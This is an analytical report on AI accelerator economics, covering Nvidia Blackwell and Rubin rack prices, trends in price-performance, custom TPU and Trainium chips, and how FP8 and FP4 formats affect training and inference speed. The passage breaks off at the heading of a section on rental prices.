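In March 2024, before Blackwell shipped, Jensen Huang told CNBC that one GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000. But most buyers don't order single GPUs. Nvidia's main Blackwell product is the NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that links 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs so they work as one machine. The GB200 NVL72 came first, and the GB300 NVL72 followed in 2025.

The best evidence on rack prices comes from Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), published on the website of the venture capital firm Wing. Data Gravity reviewed recent purchase orders for GB300 racks and found a price of just under $5.0 million per rack, with the figures changed slightly to protect the buyer's identity. These were small orders, and the largest cloud companies pay less. Morgan Stanley estimates they pay about $4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest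 AI systems now cost $7.8 million*.

Three of the module prices below are inferred. Epoch AI's price-performance scores, discussed in the next part, imply about $37,000 for the GB200's GPU and $42,000 for the GB300's. Morgan Stanley expects the next generation's GPU to cost $55,000. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, reports that this is 57 percent more than the Blackwell GPU, which implies a Blackwell price of about $35,000.

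| What the price covers | Per rack ($ million) | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| B200 module, from production cost and margin | – | $32,000 |
| GB200 module, from Epoch AI's score | – | $37,000 |
| GB300 module, from Morgan Stanley's figures | – | $35,000 |
| GB300 module, from Epoch AI's score | – | $42,000 |
| GB300 module, small orders | – | $47,000 |
| GB200 rack, press reports | 2.8–3.4 | $39,000–47,000 |
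| GB300 rack, largest cloud companies | 4.0 | $56,000 |
| GB300 rack, small orders | 5.0 | $69,000 |
| GB300 rack, press reports | 6.0–6.5 | $83,000–90,000 |
| GB300 rack, small orders, installed | 5.7 | $79,000 |

The installed price includes the equipment that makes a rack usable in an existing data centre, but not the building, storage or central network switches. Data Gravity calculates that five years of electricity, even at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost less than a fifth of the installed price.

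Some of these prices are hard to reconcile. In the small orders, GPU modules make up about two thirds of the rack's price. At that share, the GPUs in a $3 million GB200 rack would cost about $28,000 each, not $37,000. Either the early press reports were too low or the largest buyers paid less per module than Epoch AI assumes.

### The gain over the H100

The next table uses the 16-bit speed of the GPUs in the GB200 and GB300 NVL72 racks, which is 2.53 times the H100's in both cases. The doubling times assume two years between the H100 and the GB200, and two and a half between the H100 and the GB300. Prices are not adjusted for inflation.

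| Prices compared, per GPU | H100 | Blackwell | Gain per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, H100 in 2023 and GB200 | $30,000 | $37,300 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Modules, H100 in 2025 and GB200 | $26,000 | $37,300 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Patel and Wong's DGX price and GB200 rack | $33,750 | $41,700 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Pascal's DGX price and GB200 rack | $45,000 | $41,700 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Patel and Wong's DGX price and GB300 rack, largest buyers | $33,750 | $55,600 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
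| Pascal's DGX price and GB300 rack, small orders | $45,000 | $69,000 | 1.6 | 3.5 |

The GB200 matched or beat a 2.5-year doubling time on every comparison. The GB300 fell short on both of its comparisons, because it costs considerably more than the GB200 and is no faster in 16-bit arithmetic. It adds memory and a faster 4-bit mode. A developer who trains in 16 or 8 bits therefore gets less peak speed per dollar from the GB300.

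The rack comparisons slightly understate Blackwell's price-performance relative to the H100's. An H100 server links only eight GPUs, so connecting 72 requires nine servers and a network whose cost the table omits. The price of an NVL72 includes the links among all 72 of its GPUs.

### What a dollar bought each quarter

Comparing two products leaves out how many of each people bought. Epoch AI addressed this in 2026 by estimating the average price-performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025. The study covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter:

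performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)

This is an average weighted by spending, so a chip that accounts for half the spending in a quarter counts for half the result. Performance means peak bit-operations per second. Prices cover only the module and are in late-2025 dollars.

On this measure, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), which means performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). Without the inflation adjustment, it grew 45 percent a year and doubled every 1.9 years.

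The table gives performance per dollar in selected quarters, scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1. The averages and shares follow from Epoch AI's spending figures.

| Quarter | H100/H200 | GB200 | GB300 | Average of all chips | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.80 | – | – | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.89 | – | – | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 0.90 | 1.72 | – | 1.29 | 20% |
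| Q2 2025 | 0.99 | 1.74 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 2.33 | 2.32 | 79% |

From 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance improved by only 6 percent a year, because people kept buying the H100 and its price barely fell. Price-performance then roughly doubled each year as spending moved to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

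According to the same figures, quarterly spending rose 2.7-fold and performance per dollar 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Together they multiplied the computing power bought each quarter by 6.6, and price-performance accounted for almost half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. In Epoch AI's 2023 analysis of training runs, hardware had contributed only about a fifth of the growth.

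#### How much depends on the GB300's 4-bit speed

Switching to fewer bits normally leaves bit-operations per second unchanged, but the GB300 performs 50 percent more of them in 4-bit mode than in 8-bit mode. Its 4-bit mode runs at 15 petaFLOP/s, three times its 8-bit speed.

Epoch AI's score of 2.33 for the GB300 evidently uses the chip's 4-bit speed. With the 8-bit speed, that score would imply a price of $28,000, well below the GB200's. With the 4-bit speed, it implies $42,000, which also fits Epoch AI's statement that a GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's 2016 launch price after inflation. At its 8-bit speed, the GB300 would score about 1.55, less than the GB200.

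The GB300 matters for the trend because it took more than half of all spending in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* found that the B300 generation had come to supply most of the computing capacity Nvidia sold. Refitting the trend with the GB300 at its 8-bit speed lowers growth from 49 to about 40 percent a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 to about 2.0 years. Most developers can run models at 4 bits, but training at 4 bits is newer and harder, so the slower figure is probably more accurate for training.

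The fitted line also rises faster than the average did between the first and last quarters. The average grew 2.5-fold over those two and three-quarter years, or a doubling every 2.1 years. The line is steeper because the average was flat early on and rose sharply later. For Nvidia's A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300 alone, the first and last quarters give a doubling time of 1.8 years, so the spread of cheaper custom chips did not drive the growth.

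### Why 1.7 years and 2.5 years can both be right

Epoch AI's overview of AI chips gives a long-run doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s and describes Blackwell as continuing this pattern. Epoch AI's other figure, 1.7 years, is compatible with this because the two figures cover different periods, weight the chips differently and measure different things.

Twelve quarters of data are thin evidence for a steady rate, even with a fairly narrow confidence interval, because a new generation arrives only every two years or so and the series contains one large jump. The series begins when the H100 was scarce and expensive and ends just after Blackwell had taken over. If buyers had kept buying the same mix of chips at the same prices for one more year, through 2026, the endpoints would give a doubling time of 2.8 years instead of 2.1.

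Epoch AI weights its average by spending, so the average changes only as buyers switch to a new chip, whereas a trend fitted to release dates counts the chip in full on the day it appears. The two methods should give similar growth rates over many generations, but over three years a single change of generation appears in the weighted average as a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb.

The choice of measure probably explains most of the remaining difference. Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of a 2.46-year doubling time used FP32 speed without tensor cores. The bit-operations measure uses each chip's best format, including tensor cores and the GB300's unusually fast 4-bit mode. Measured this way, growth is fast even over nine years. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. A good part of that is the one-time gain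 from tensor cores.

The better figure for what buyers of AI chips got between 2023 and 2025 is 1.7 years, or 2.0 years for those who did not use 4-bit precision. Extending either figure over decades would be a mistake.

### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google's TPU v6e had the best score in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025, at 5.88. Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.38 and the GB300 scored 2.33. But Epoch AI priced each chip at what it cost its first owner, so the prices for Google's and Amazon's chips leave out the kind of markup that Nvidia's customers pay.

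The GB200 would have scored about 10, well above the TPU, if Epoch AI had priced it similarly, at the $6,400 it costs Nvidia to make a Blackwell GPU. The TPU v6e would score the same as a GB300 if Google sold it at a gross margin of 60 percent, and Trainium2 would do so if Amazon sold it at a margin of 47 percent. The scores therefore show how much Google and Amazon save by avoiding Nvidia's markup, and are poor evidence that their chips are better.

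Google now sells TPUs to other companies, which makes a fairer comparison possible. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) lists Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as customers. In its 8-bit test on one open model, the newer TPU v7 delivered up to 50 percent more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300, a much smaller advantage than the v6e's scores would suggest.

Amazon's newer chip, Trainium3, also does well. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) replayed recorded sessions of AI coding agents on several chips and compared the work done per dollar of total ownership cost. Trainium3 beat every other chip except Nvidia's new Rubin. Amazon's engineers helped validate the experiments, and part of the advantage comes from Amazon's cheap supply chain.

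Custom chips still took only a small share of spending in Epoch AI's series, which stops at the end of 2025, but that share may have grown since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. OpenAI has also designed a chip with Broadcom and claims it has up to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt of Nvidia's flagship, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports.

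### What peak speed leaves out

All the ratios so far use peak arithmetic speed, which can be a bad guide to how much work a chip does. The H200, for example, has the same peak speed as the H100 but costs about $4,000 more, so its price-performance is worse by this measure. Buyers paid extra for its memory capacity and bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 gigabytes of memory for the H200 and 80 for the H100, and 43 percent more memory bandwidth for the H200.

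Memory matters most for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one the GPUs must read the model's parameters from memory. Requests served together can share each read, but each request also needs its own working memory, which grows with the length of the text.

Suppose a model takes up 600 gigabytes of memory. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, which leaves 5 gigabytes per GPU for requests. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves 280 per GPU, or 56 times as much. The rack can therefore serve far more long requests at once, although its 8-bit speed per GPU is only 2.5 times that of an H100. The rack's GPUs must exchange data constantly to share one copy of the model, so the links between them also matter.

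Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to account for memory and communication between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a GB300 in an NVL72 rack has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the index's agentic workloads, in which an AI system works through a long task. It also has 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 with the same silicon on an eight-GPU board, because it is linked to more GPUs.

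At the module prices implied by Epoch AI's scores, a 25-fold gain in capacity is a 15-fold gain per dollar, while 8-bit peak speed per dollar rose about 1.6-fold. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* shows a similar but smaller gap across the whole market, where 8-bit computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

These numbers depend heavily on the workload. A small model that fits easily into one H100 should gain much less from a GB300. A system that serves more people at once also serves each of them more slowly, so inference capacity has no single value. In one benchmark that Nexithon Technologies describes, a Rubin rack produced about 49,000 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, but each user got only 32 per second, compared with 161 when there were five requests. Software and storage also affect throughput. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius got 3.7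 times as many tokens per GPU-hour from a server with eight B300s by keeping earlier context in shared flash storage instead of recomputing it.

Cotra forecast the price of computation for training, where GPUs do more arithmetic for each byte they read than in inference, so the 25-fold gain mostly lies outside her forecast. The gain still matters for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, because generating the attempts is inference. Peak speed therefore understates Blackwell's benefit to developers who spend much of their training budget this way.

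### Rubin

Nvidia says its next generation, Rubin, is in full production, but the prices in circulation are outside estimates. Morgan Stanley expects the largest cloud companies to pay $7.8 million for a rack of 72 GPUs, or $108,000 per GPU, nearly twice its figure for the GB300. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* notes that this is the buyer's cost, not Nvidia's. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, reports that Bernstein puts the price at $9.1 million and expects the new high-bandwidth memory to reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027. That is about three times what memory cost in the B200. In Morgan Stanley's breakdown, memory makes up a quarter of the rack's price, up from about a tenth. Hashrate Index gives a 4-bit training speed of 35 petaFLOP/s per GPU, 2.3 times the GB300's, so at Morgan Stanley's prices a dollar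 buys only about 20 percent more peak speed. The gain in inference appears much larger. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, measured five times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack on one model, using early engineering samples.

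## Gains from lower-precision arithmetic

Between the A100 and the B200, price-performance doubled every 5.2, 2.5 or 1.2 years, depending only on the number format. The fastest rate assumes that a developer moved from 16-bit arithmetic on the A100 to 8-bit on the H100 and 4-bit on the B200, so it applies to training only if models train well in those formats. They mostly do, but in measured training runs, the smaller formats have increased speed much less than they increase peak performance.

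### How each format stores a number

A floating-point format works like scientific notation in base two. The exponent sets a power of two, and the mantissa holds the digits after a leading 1, which the chip doesn't need to store. For most values:

value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − bias)

The bias is a constant that allows negative powers of two. The table shows what four formats make of π, or 3.14159.

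| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | π becomes | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.1415927 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.140625 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 (the more precise version) | 4 | 3 | 3.25 | 448 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 but less precision, while FP8 and FP4 have less range and less precision than FP32. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

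### Why smaller numbers are faster to multiply

A chip multiplies two floating-point numbers by adding their exponents and multiplying their mantissas. Multiplying the mantissas takes most of the circuitry because, as in long multiplication, every digit of one must be multiplied by every digit of the other. Counting the leading 1, FP32 needs 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. BF16 needs 64, FP8 needs 16 and FP4 needs 4.

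FP8 is twice as fast as BF16 on the H100 and B200, although by this count it should be four times as fast on the same area of silicon. A chip also has to add each product to a running total, which stays in a larger format so that rounding errors don't build up. It also has to move the numbers to the multipliers, and the same wires carry twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, which fits the observed doubling in speed.

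### How scaling factors keep small formats usable

Many numbers in a neural network are far below 0.5, the smallest positive value in FP4, and would round to zero. Software therefore divides each small block of numbers by a shared scaling factor before rounding, and the chip multiplies by that factor afterwards.

Suppose a block contains 0.012, −0.03, 0.0005 and 0.06. Dividing by a scaling factor of 0.01 turns the largest value into 6, the top of the FP4 range. The four numbers become 1.2, −3, 0.05 and 6, which round to 1, −3, 0 and 6. Multiplying by 0.01 gives 0.01, −0.03, 0 and 0.06, which is fairly close to the original. If the block also contains an outlier of 0.6, the factor has to rise to 0.1, and the first four numbers come back as 0, −0.05, 0 and 0.05. Smaller blocks are better because an outlier then reduces the precision of fewer other values.

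*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by Nvidia, compares the two 4-bit formats that Blackwell chips support. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers and only allows scaling factors that are powers of two. In the example, it would have to round the factor of 0.01 up to 0.0156, so the largest number would become 3.84 and the format's top value of 6 would go unused. Nvidia's own format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's factor in FP8, with one more factor in FP32 for the whole matrix. The block factors add a quarter of a bit per number in MXFP4 and half a bit in NVFP4.

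Training in 4 bits takes further precautions. Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, in many tiny steps, and most steps are too small to change a 4-bit number. The software therefore keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and makes a new 4-bit copy for the multiplications. Nvidia's method adds three more measures:

- It rounds gradients, the numbers that tell the software how to adjust the weights, up or down at random. A value of 0.3 becomes 0.5 with 60 percent probability and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.3. Ordinary rounding would give 0.5 every time, and such errors would add up.
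- It spreads outliers over their neighbours with a random Hadamard transform, which adds and subtracts the numbers in a group in a set pattern. Transforming both inputs of a matrix multiplication leaves the exact result unchanged.
- It keeps about 15 percent of the layers, mostly the last ones, in a larger format. With every layer in FP4, training diverges, meaning that the model gets worse instead of better.

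Keeping some multiplications in BF16 reduces the speedup. If 15 percent of them run in BF16 and the rest run four times as fast, the total time is 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.36 of the all-BF16 time, a 2.8-fold speedup instead of a fourfold one.

### Three chips in three formats

The next table uses the same module prices throughout: $15,000 for the A100 (its estimated 2020 price), $30,000 for the H100 in 2023 and $32,000 for the B200. Speeds are peak rates for dense arithmetic, and the B200 came 4.4 years after the A100.

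| Speed per $1,000 | A100 | H100 | B200 | Gain, A100 to B200 | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general-purpose units (TFLOP/s) | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| BF16, tensor cores (TFLOP/s) | 20.8 | 33.0 | 70.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Smallest floating-point format: BF16, FP8, FP4 (TFLOP/s) | 20.8 | 66.0 | 281 | 13.5 | 1.2 |
| Bit-operations (trillion per second) | 333 | 528 | 1,125 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

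The A100's price is the least reliable figure here. Its 2023 price of $12,000 would make the first three doubling times 8.3, 3.1 and 1.3 years. The choice of format still affects the doubling times far more than the choice of price does.

Counting bit-operations removes the gain from smaller formats, so the result is the same 2.5 years as for BF16.

The 1.2-year doubling time also depends on leaving out integer formats. According to NVIDIA's *A100 datasheet*, the A100 could already do 1,248 trillion 4-bit integer operations per second in 2020. The B200's 4-bit speed is 7.2 times that, the same ratio as in BF16, so counting integer formats returns the doubling time to 2.5 years. Leaving them out is right for training, though, because a format that can't train a model adds nothing to training FLOP per dollar. Integers are evenly spaced, which makes them poorly suited to gradients that range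 over many orders of magnitude, and developers used the A100's integer modes mainly to run finished models.

### What training runs gained

NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* gives training speeds measured on B200s with 8-billion-parameter models.

| Format | Speed per GPU (TFLOP/s) | Share of the format's peak | Gain over BF16 | Gain in peak speed |
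|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,165 | 52% | – | – |
| FP8 | 1,547 | 34% | 1.33 | 2 |
| NVFP4 | 1,850 | 21% | 1.59 | 4 |

These results are about what one would expect if smaller formats sped up only half of the training time. Doubling the speed of that half cuts the total time to 75 percent, a 1.33-fold gain, and quadrupling it cuts the total to 62.5 percent, a 1.6-fold gain. If so, even infinitely fast low-precision arithmetic would only double the speed of the run. The match is partly luck, because the NVFP4 run kept its last four layers in BF16 and processed twice as many sequences at a time. Larger models spend more of their time on big matrix multiplications, so they probably gain more.

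The B200's BF16 utilisation of 52 percent matches that of the A100 experiment Lohn and Musser cited, so a developer's gain in practice is fairly easy to estimate. Moving from BF16 on an A100 to FP8 on a B200 gave 3.4 × 1.33 ≈ 4.5 times as much training per dollar, a doubling every 2.0 years. Moving to NVFP4 instead gave 5.4 times as much, a doubling every 1.8 years. Both doubling times are more realistic than 1.2 years.

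### Training in 8 bits

The H100 has had FP8 tensor cores since 2022, but no developer described a leading model trained with them until more than two years later. In December 2024, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model trained with FP8. According to DeepSeek's retrospective, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no open-source large model had used FP8 for training before.

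The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains why hardware support for FP8 wasn't enough on its own. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. In FP8 mode, their tensor cores kept only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test that added up 4,096 products at a time, this caused errors of up to nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek's engineers therefore moved the partial total to the GPU's general-purpose units after every 128 products and added the partial totals together there in FP32. They also gave a separate scaling factor to each group of 128 activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and to each 128-by-128 block of weights.

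Before the main run, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, in both FP8 and BF16. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, differed by less than 0.25 percent between the two formats, which is within the normal variation from run to run.

*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of FP8 training stability, treats DeepSeek's custom software as evidence that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to be worth using. That seems right for openly described models, but companies that publish less may have used FP8 earlier.

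The delay is typical. In *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), Epoch AI found that FP16 and BF16 each took about three years to reach half of new models and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it would be standard by around 2028. The analysis covers only the 272 of 837 notable models whose training format Epoch AI could identify, and it omits many recent high-profile models. The first models to use a new format tended to be among the largest of their year, so the largest developers probably switched sooner than the average suggests.

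### Training in 4 bits

Nvidia's 2025 report describes the first long public test of 4-bit training, in which a model with 12 billion parameters was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Nvidia also trained the same model in FP8. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 percent higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 percent higher at the end. The two models scored about the same on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the FP8 model 62.62 percent. In coding, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7 percent and the FP8 model 59.5 percent, a difference Nvidia suspects is noise. Switching to BF16 for the last part of training narrowed the gap in loss.

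The largest public example is a model that Nvidia released in June 2026 and described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). As a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the usual six operations per active parameter per token. That is twice the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 but far less than the largest training runs used.

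A full comparison run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so Nvidia instead copied the model at three points in its training, trained the copies in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4 percent higher on average. This probably understates the true gap, because each copy had done its earlier training in 4 bits. In two of the three comparisons, the gap was still growing at the end. In the third it shrank to 0.03 percent, but training had by then become unstable. Switching to BF16 did not fix the instability, so FP4 was probably not the cause.

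In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on a trillion tokens each, keeping the last 15 percent of layers in BF16. With their improved method, the final loss was less than 1.2 percent above that of BF16 training for the smaller model and less than 0.81 percent above it for the larger one. With Nvidia's older method, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger, respectively. When they put all the smaller model's layers in FP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens.

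They also found that the ranking of different methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better early on. Short experiments are therefore poor evidence for 4-bit training. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that is just about long enough, in which an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 160 billion tokens. With NVFP4, the final loss was 0.9 to 2.9 percent higher than with BF16, depending on the software. With MXFP4, it was 6.5 percent higher in one version and 2.1 percent higher in another that added a Hadamard transform.

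A much shorter experiment by AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, measured how much extra training it takes to close a gap in loss. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model until it reached a set loss, which took 20 percent more steps in MXFP4 than in BF16. Some weights kept flipping between two neighbouring 4-bit values although the master copy hardly changed. Resetting those weights to the nearest 4-bit value cut the overhead to 5 percent, which is a single interval between measurements. They simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on older chips, so the experiment did not measure how fast MXFP4 runs.

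| Source | Parameters (billion) | Tokens | Loss above the comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 | 10 trillion | 1.5% (FP8) |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 | 20 trillion | under 0.4% (BF16, short comparisons) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 | 1 trillion | under 0.81% (BF16) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 | 1 trillion | under 1.2% (BF16) |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, NVFP4 runs | 8 | 160 billion | 0.9–2.9% (BF16) |
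| Wang and colleagues | 20 | 2 billion | 0.2% (BF16) |

Closing a 1 percent gap in loss can take a lot of extra training, especially late in a long run, when loss falls more slowly. In Nvidia's speed test, NVFP4 was only 20 percent faster than FP8. If a 4-bit run needs 20 percent more steps to reach the same loss, as AMD's did before the fix, the extra steps cancel that gain. FP4 can clearly train a large, capable model, but it is still uncertain whether it makes training much cheaper than FP8, at least on the B200.

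Many developers still use Hopper chips, so they can't yet get any extra arithmetic speed from FP4. These chips have no 4-bit floating-point circuits, according to *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026). The paper's method uses 4-bit numbers on them to reduce memory use and communication between GPUs.

### Running models in 4 bits

FP4 has spread much faster in inference than in training, where small errors can add up over trillions of tokens. SemiAnalysis says in *NVIDIA B200* that 4-bit inference became mainstream with that chip and nearly doubles throughput compared with FP8. Several developers release models with 4-bit weights. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in a 4-bit integer format and a DeepSeek model in FP4. In each model, the 4-bit weights are mainly in the experts, large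 blocks that a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few at a time.

Lower precision sometimes reduces a model's quality slightly. The 4-bit version of Nemotron 3 Ultra scored about two points lower than the 16-bit version on three coding benchmarks, including 53.9 against 56.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It scored about one point higher on GDPval, a test of professional tasks.

Older chips also benefit from lower precision, though less. On Hopper, NVIDIA stores Nemotron's weights in 4 bits and does the arithmetic with 16-bit activations. This saves memory and bandwidth, which often limit inference more than arithmetic does.

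Some of this gain reaches training through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses its experts' 4-bit (FP4) weights directly when it generates attempts at a task, which speeds up that step. When the software updates the model, it rounds these weights to FP4 but converts them to FP8 for the multiplications, so the update runs no faster than it would in FP8.

### Two earlier claims about precision

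In 2020, Cotra expected a one-time gain of about twofold from the switch to 8-bit arithmetic within five to ten years. Her 2.5-year doubling time implies four doublings in a decade, so this switch alone could have supplied a quarter of the progress she forecast. She was right about peak speed, which is exactly twice as high in FP8 as in BF16. Her timing was accurate or slightly pessimistic, since DeepSeek-V3, which was trained using FP8, came out little more than four years later. But the measured training gain on the B200 was only 1.33-fold, or about 0.4 of a doubling. Even with NVFP4, which she did not forecast, the total gain was less than twofold. Large models may well come closer to her figure.

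Epoch AI's 2022 finding that FP16 and FP32 price-performance grew at similar rates has held up less well. From the A100 to the B200, one doubled every 2.5 years and the other every 5.2. The ratio of a chip's 16-bit tensor speed to its general-purpose FP32 speed shows when they diverged:

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit tensor speed ÷ FP32 speed | 8 | 16 | 15 | 30 |

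The ratio doubled with the A100 and again with the B200 but barely changed with the H100. Comparing only the A100 and H100 would have supported Epoch AI's finding.

The finding that 16-bit and 32-bit speed followed similar trends seems to be correct for general-purpose units. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found the same pattern, with additional gains from tensor cores and new formats. But the finding doesn't apply to AI training, which runs on tensor cores. In 2022, Epoch AI doubted Bergal's much faster trend for fused multiply-adds because it rested on only nine data points. The criticism was fair, but hers was the series that measured the kind of arithmetic used in AI training.

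### Are the gains nearly used up?

Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that developers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, and that formats had little or no room to shrink further. This is hard to dispute as far as the number of bits is concerned, since chips went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and one more would leave four possible values per number. Training at 4 bits already needs scaling factors, random rounding and some layers in a larger format. Extending the 1.2-year doubling time assumes another halving about every two years, which would use up the remaining bits before 2030.

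Similar warnings have been premature before. The Decoder's *Scaling laws for precision* reports that the AI researcher Tim Dettmers thought the field had reached the limits of low precision, with even 8-bit methods struggling on the largest models. Since then, 8-bit training has worked for DeepSeek-V3 and 4-bit training for Nemotron 3 Ultra, both of which have hundreds of billions of parameters. These results are a reason to distrust confident claims about where the limit is, though they don't make 2-bit training likely.

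Developers can also still gain speed from formats that chips already support. A developer who trains in FP8 on B200s could train about 20 percent faster with NVFP4 today, and at most twice as fast if software reached the same share of peak speed in both formats. On the GB300, whose 4-bit mode is faster, the maximum is three times the speed. At a doubling every 2.5 years, these gains equal eight months to four years of ordinary progress, but a developer can make them only once.

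Chip designers can also speed up a low-precision format by giving it more of the chip. The B300 does far less 8-bit integer arithmetic than the B200 (3 quadrillion operations per second for eight GPUs, against 72 quadrillion), which presumably made room for its faster FP4. According to NVIDIA's preliminary figures, each Rubin GPU does 4 petaFLOP/s in BF16, 17.5 in FP8 and 35 in FP4. FP8 is therefore 4.4 times as fast as BF16, instead of twice as fast, which is close to the fourfold advantage one would expect from counting one-bit products. Rubin does 2.2 times as many bit-operations per second in FP8 or FP4 as in BF16, so counting bit-operations no longer removes the effect of the format.

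At Morgan Stanley's rack prices, Rubin provides about 80 percent more FP8 speed per dollar than the GB300 but 18 percent less BF16 speed per dollar, so the older GB300 is the better buy for developers who still train in 16 bits.

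## Rental prices from 2023 to 2026

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. Customers without a contract had paid over $8 an hour at the peak of the 2023 shortage. Rents for Blackwell chips rose faster than H100 rents in 2026, and by late November a rented B200 gave less 16-bit computation per dollar than a rented H100.

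Cotra based her 2020 level on a rental price of $1 an hour for a V100. This was about a third of the on-demand price and close to the price of interruptible machines, which the provider could take back. Stanford DAWN's *How do MLPerf v0.7 entries compare cost* lists Google's published prices at the time as $2.48 and $3.17, depending on the chip's memory. Cloudmaven's *Compute power in the cloud* puts the V100 at about $3 on demand from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and at $0.61 to $0.93 on interruptible machines.

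Besides electricity, networking and financing, a rent includes the provider's profit, so it can rise even when hardware gets no more expensive to make.

### The fall to $1.70

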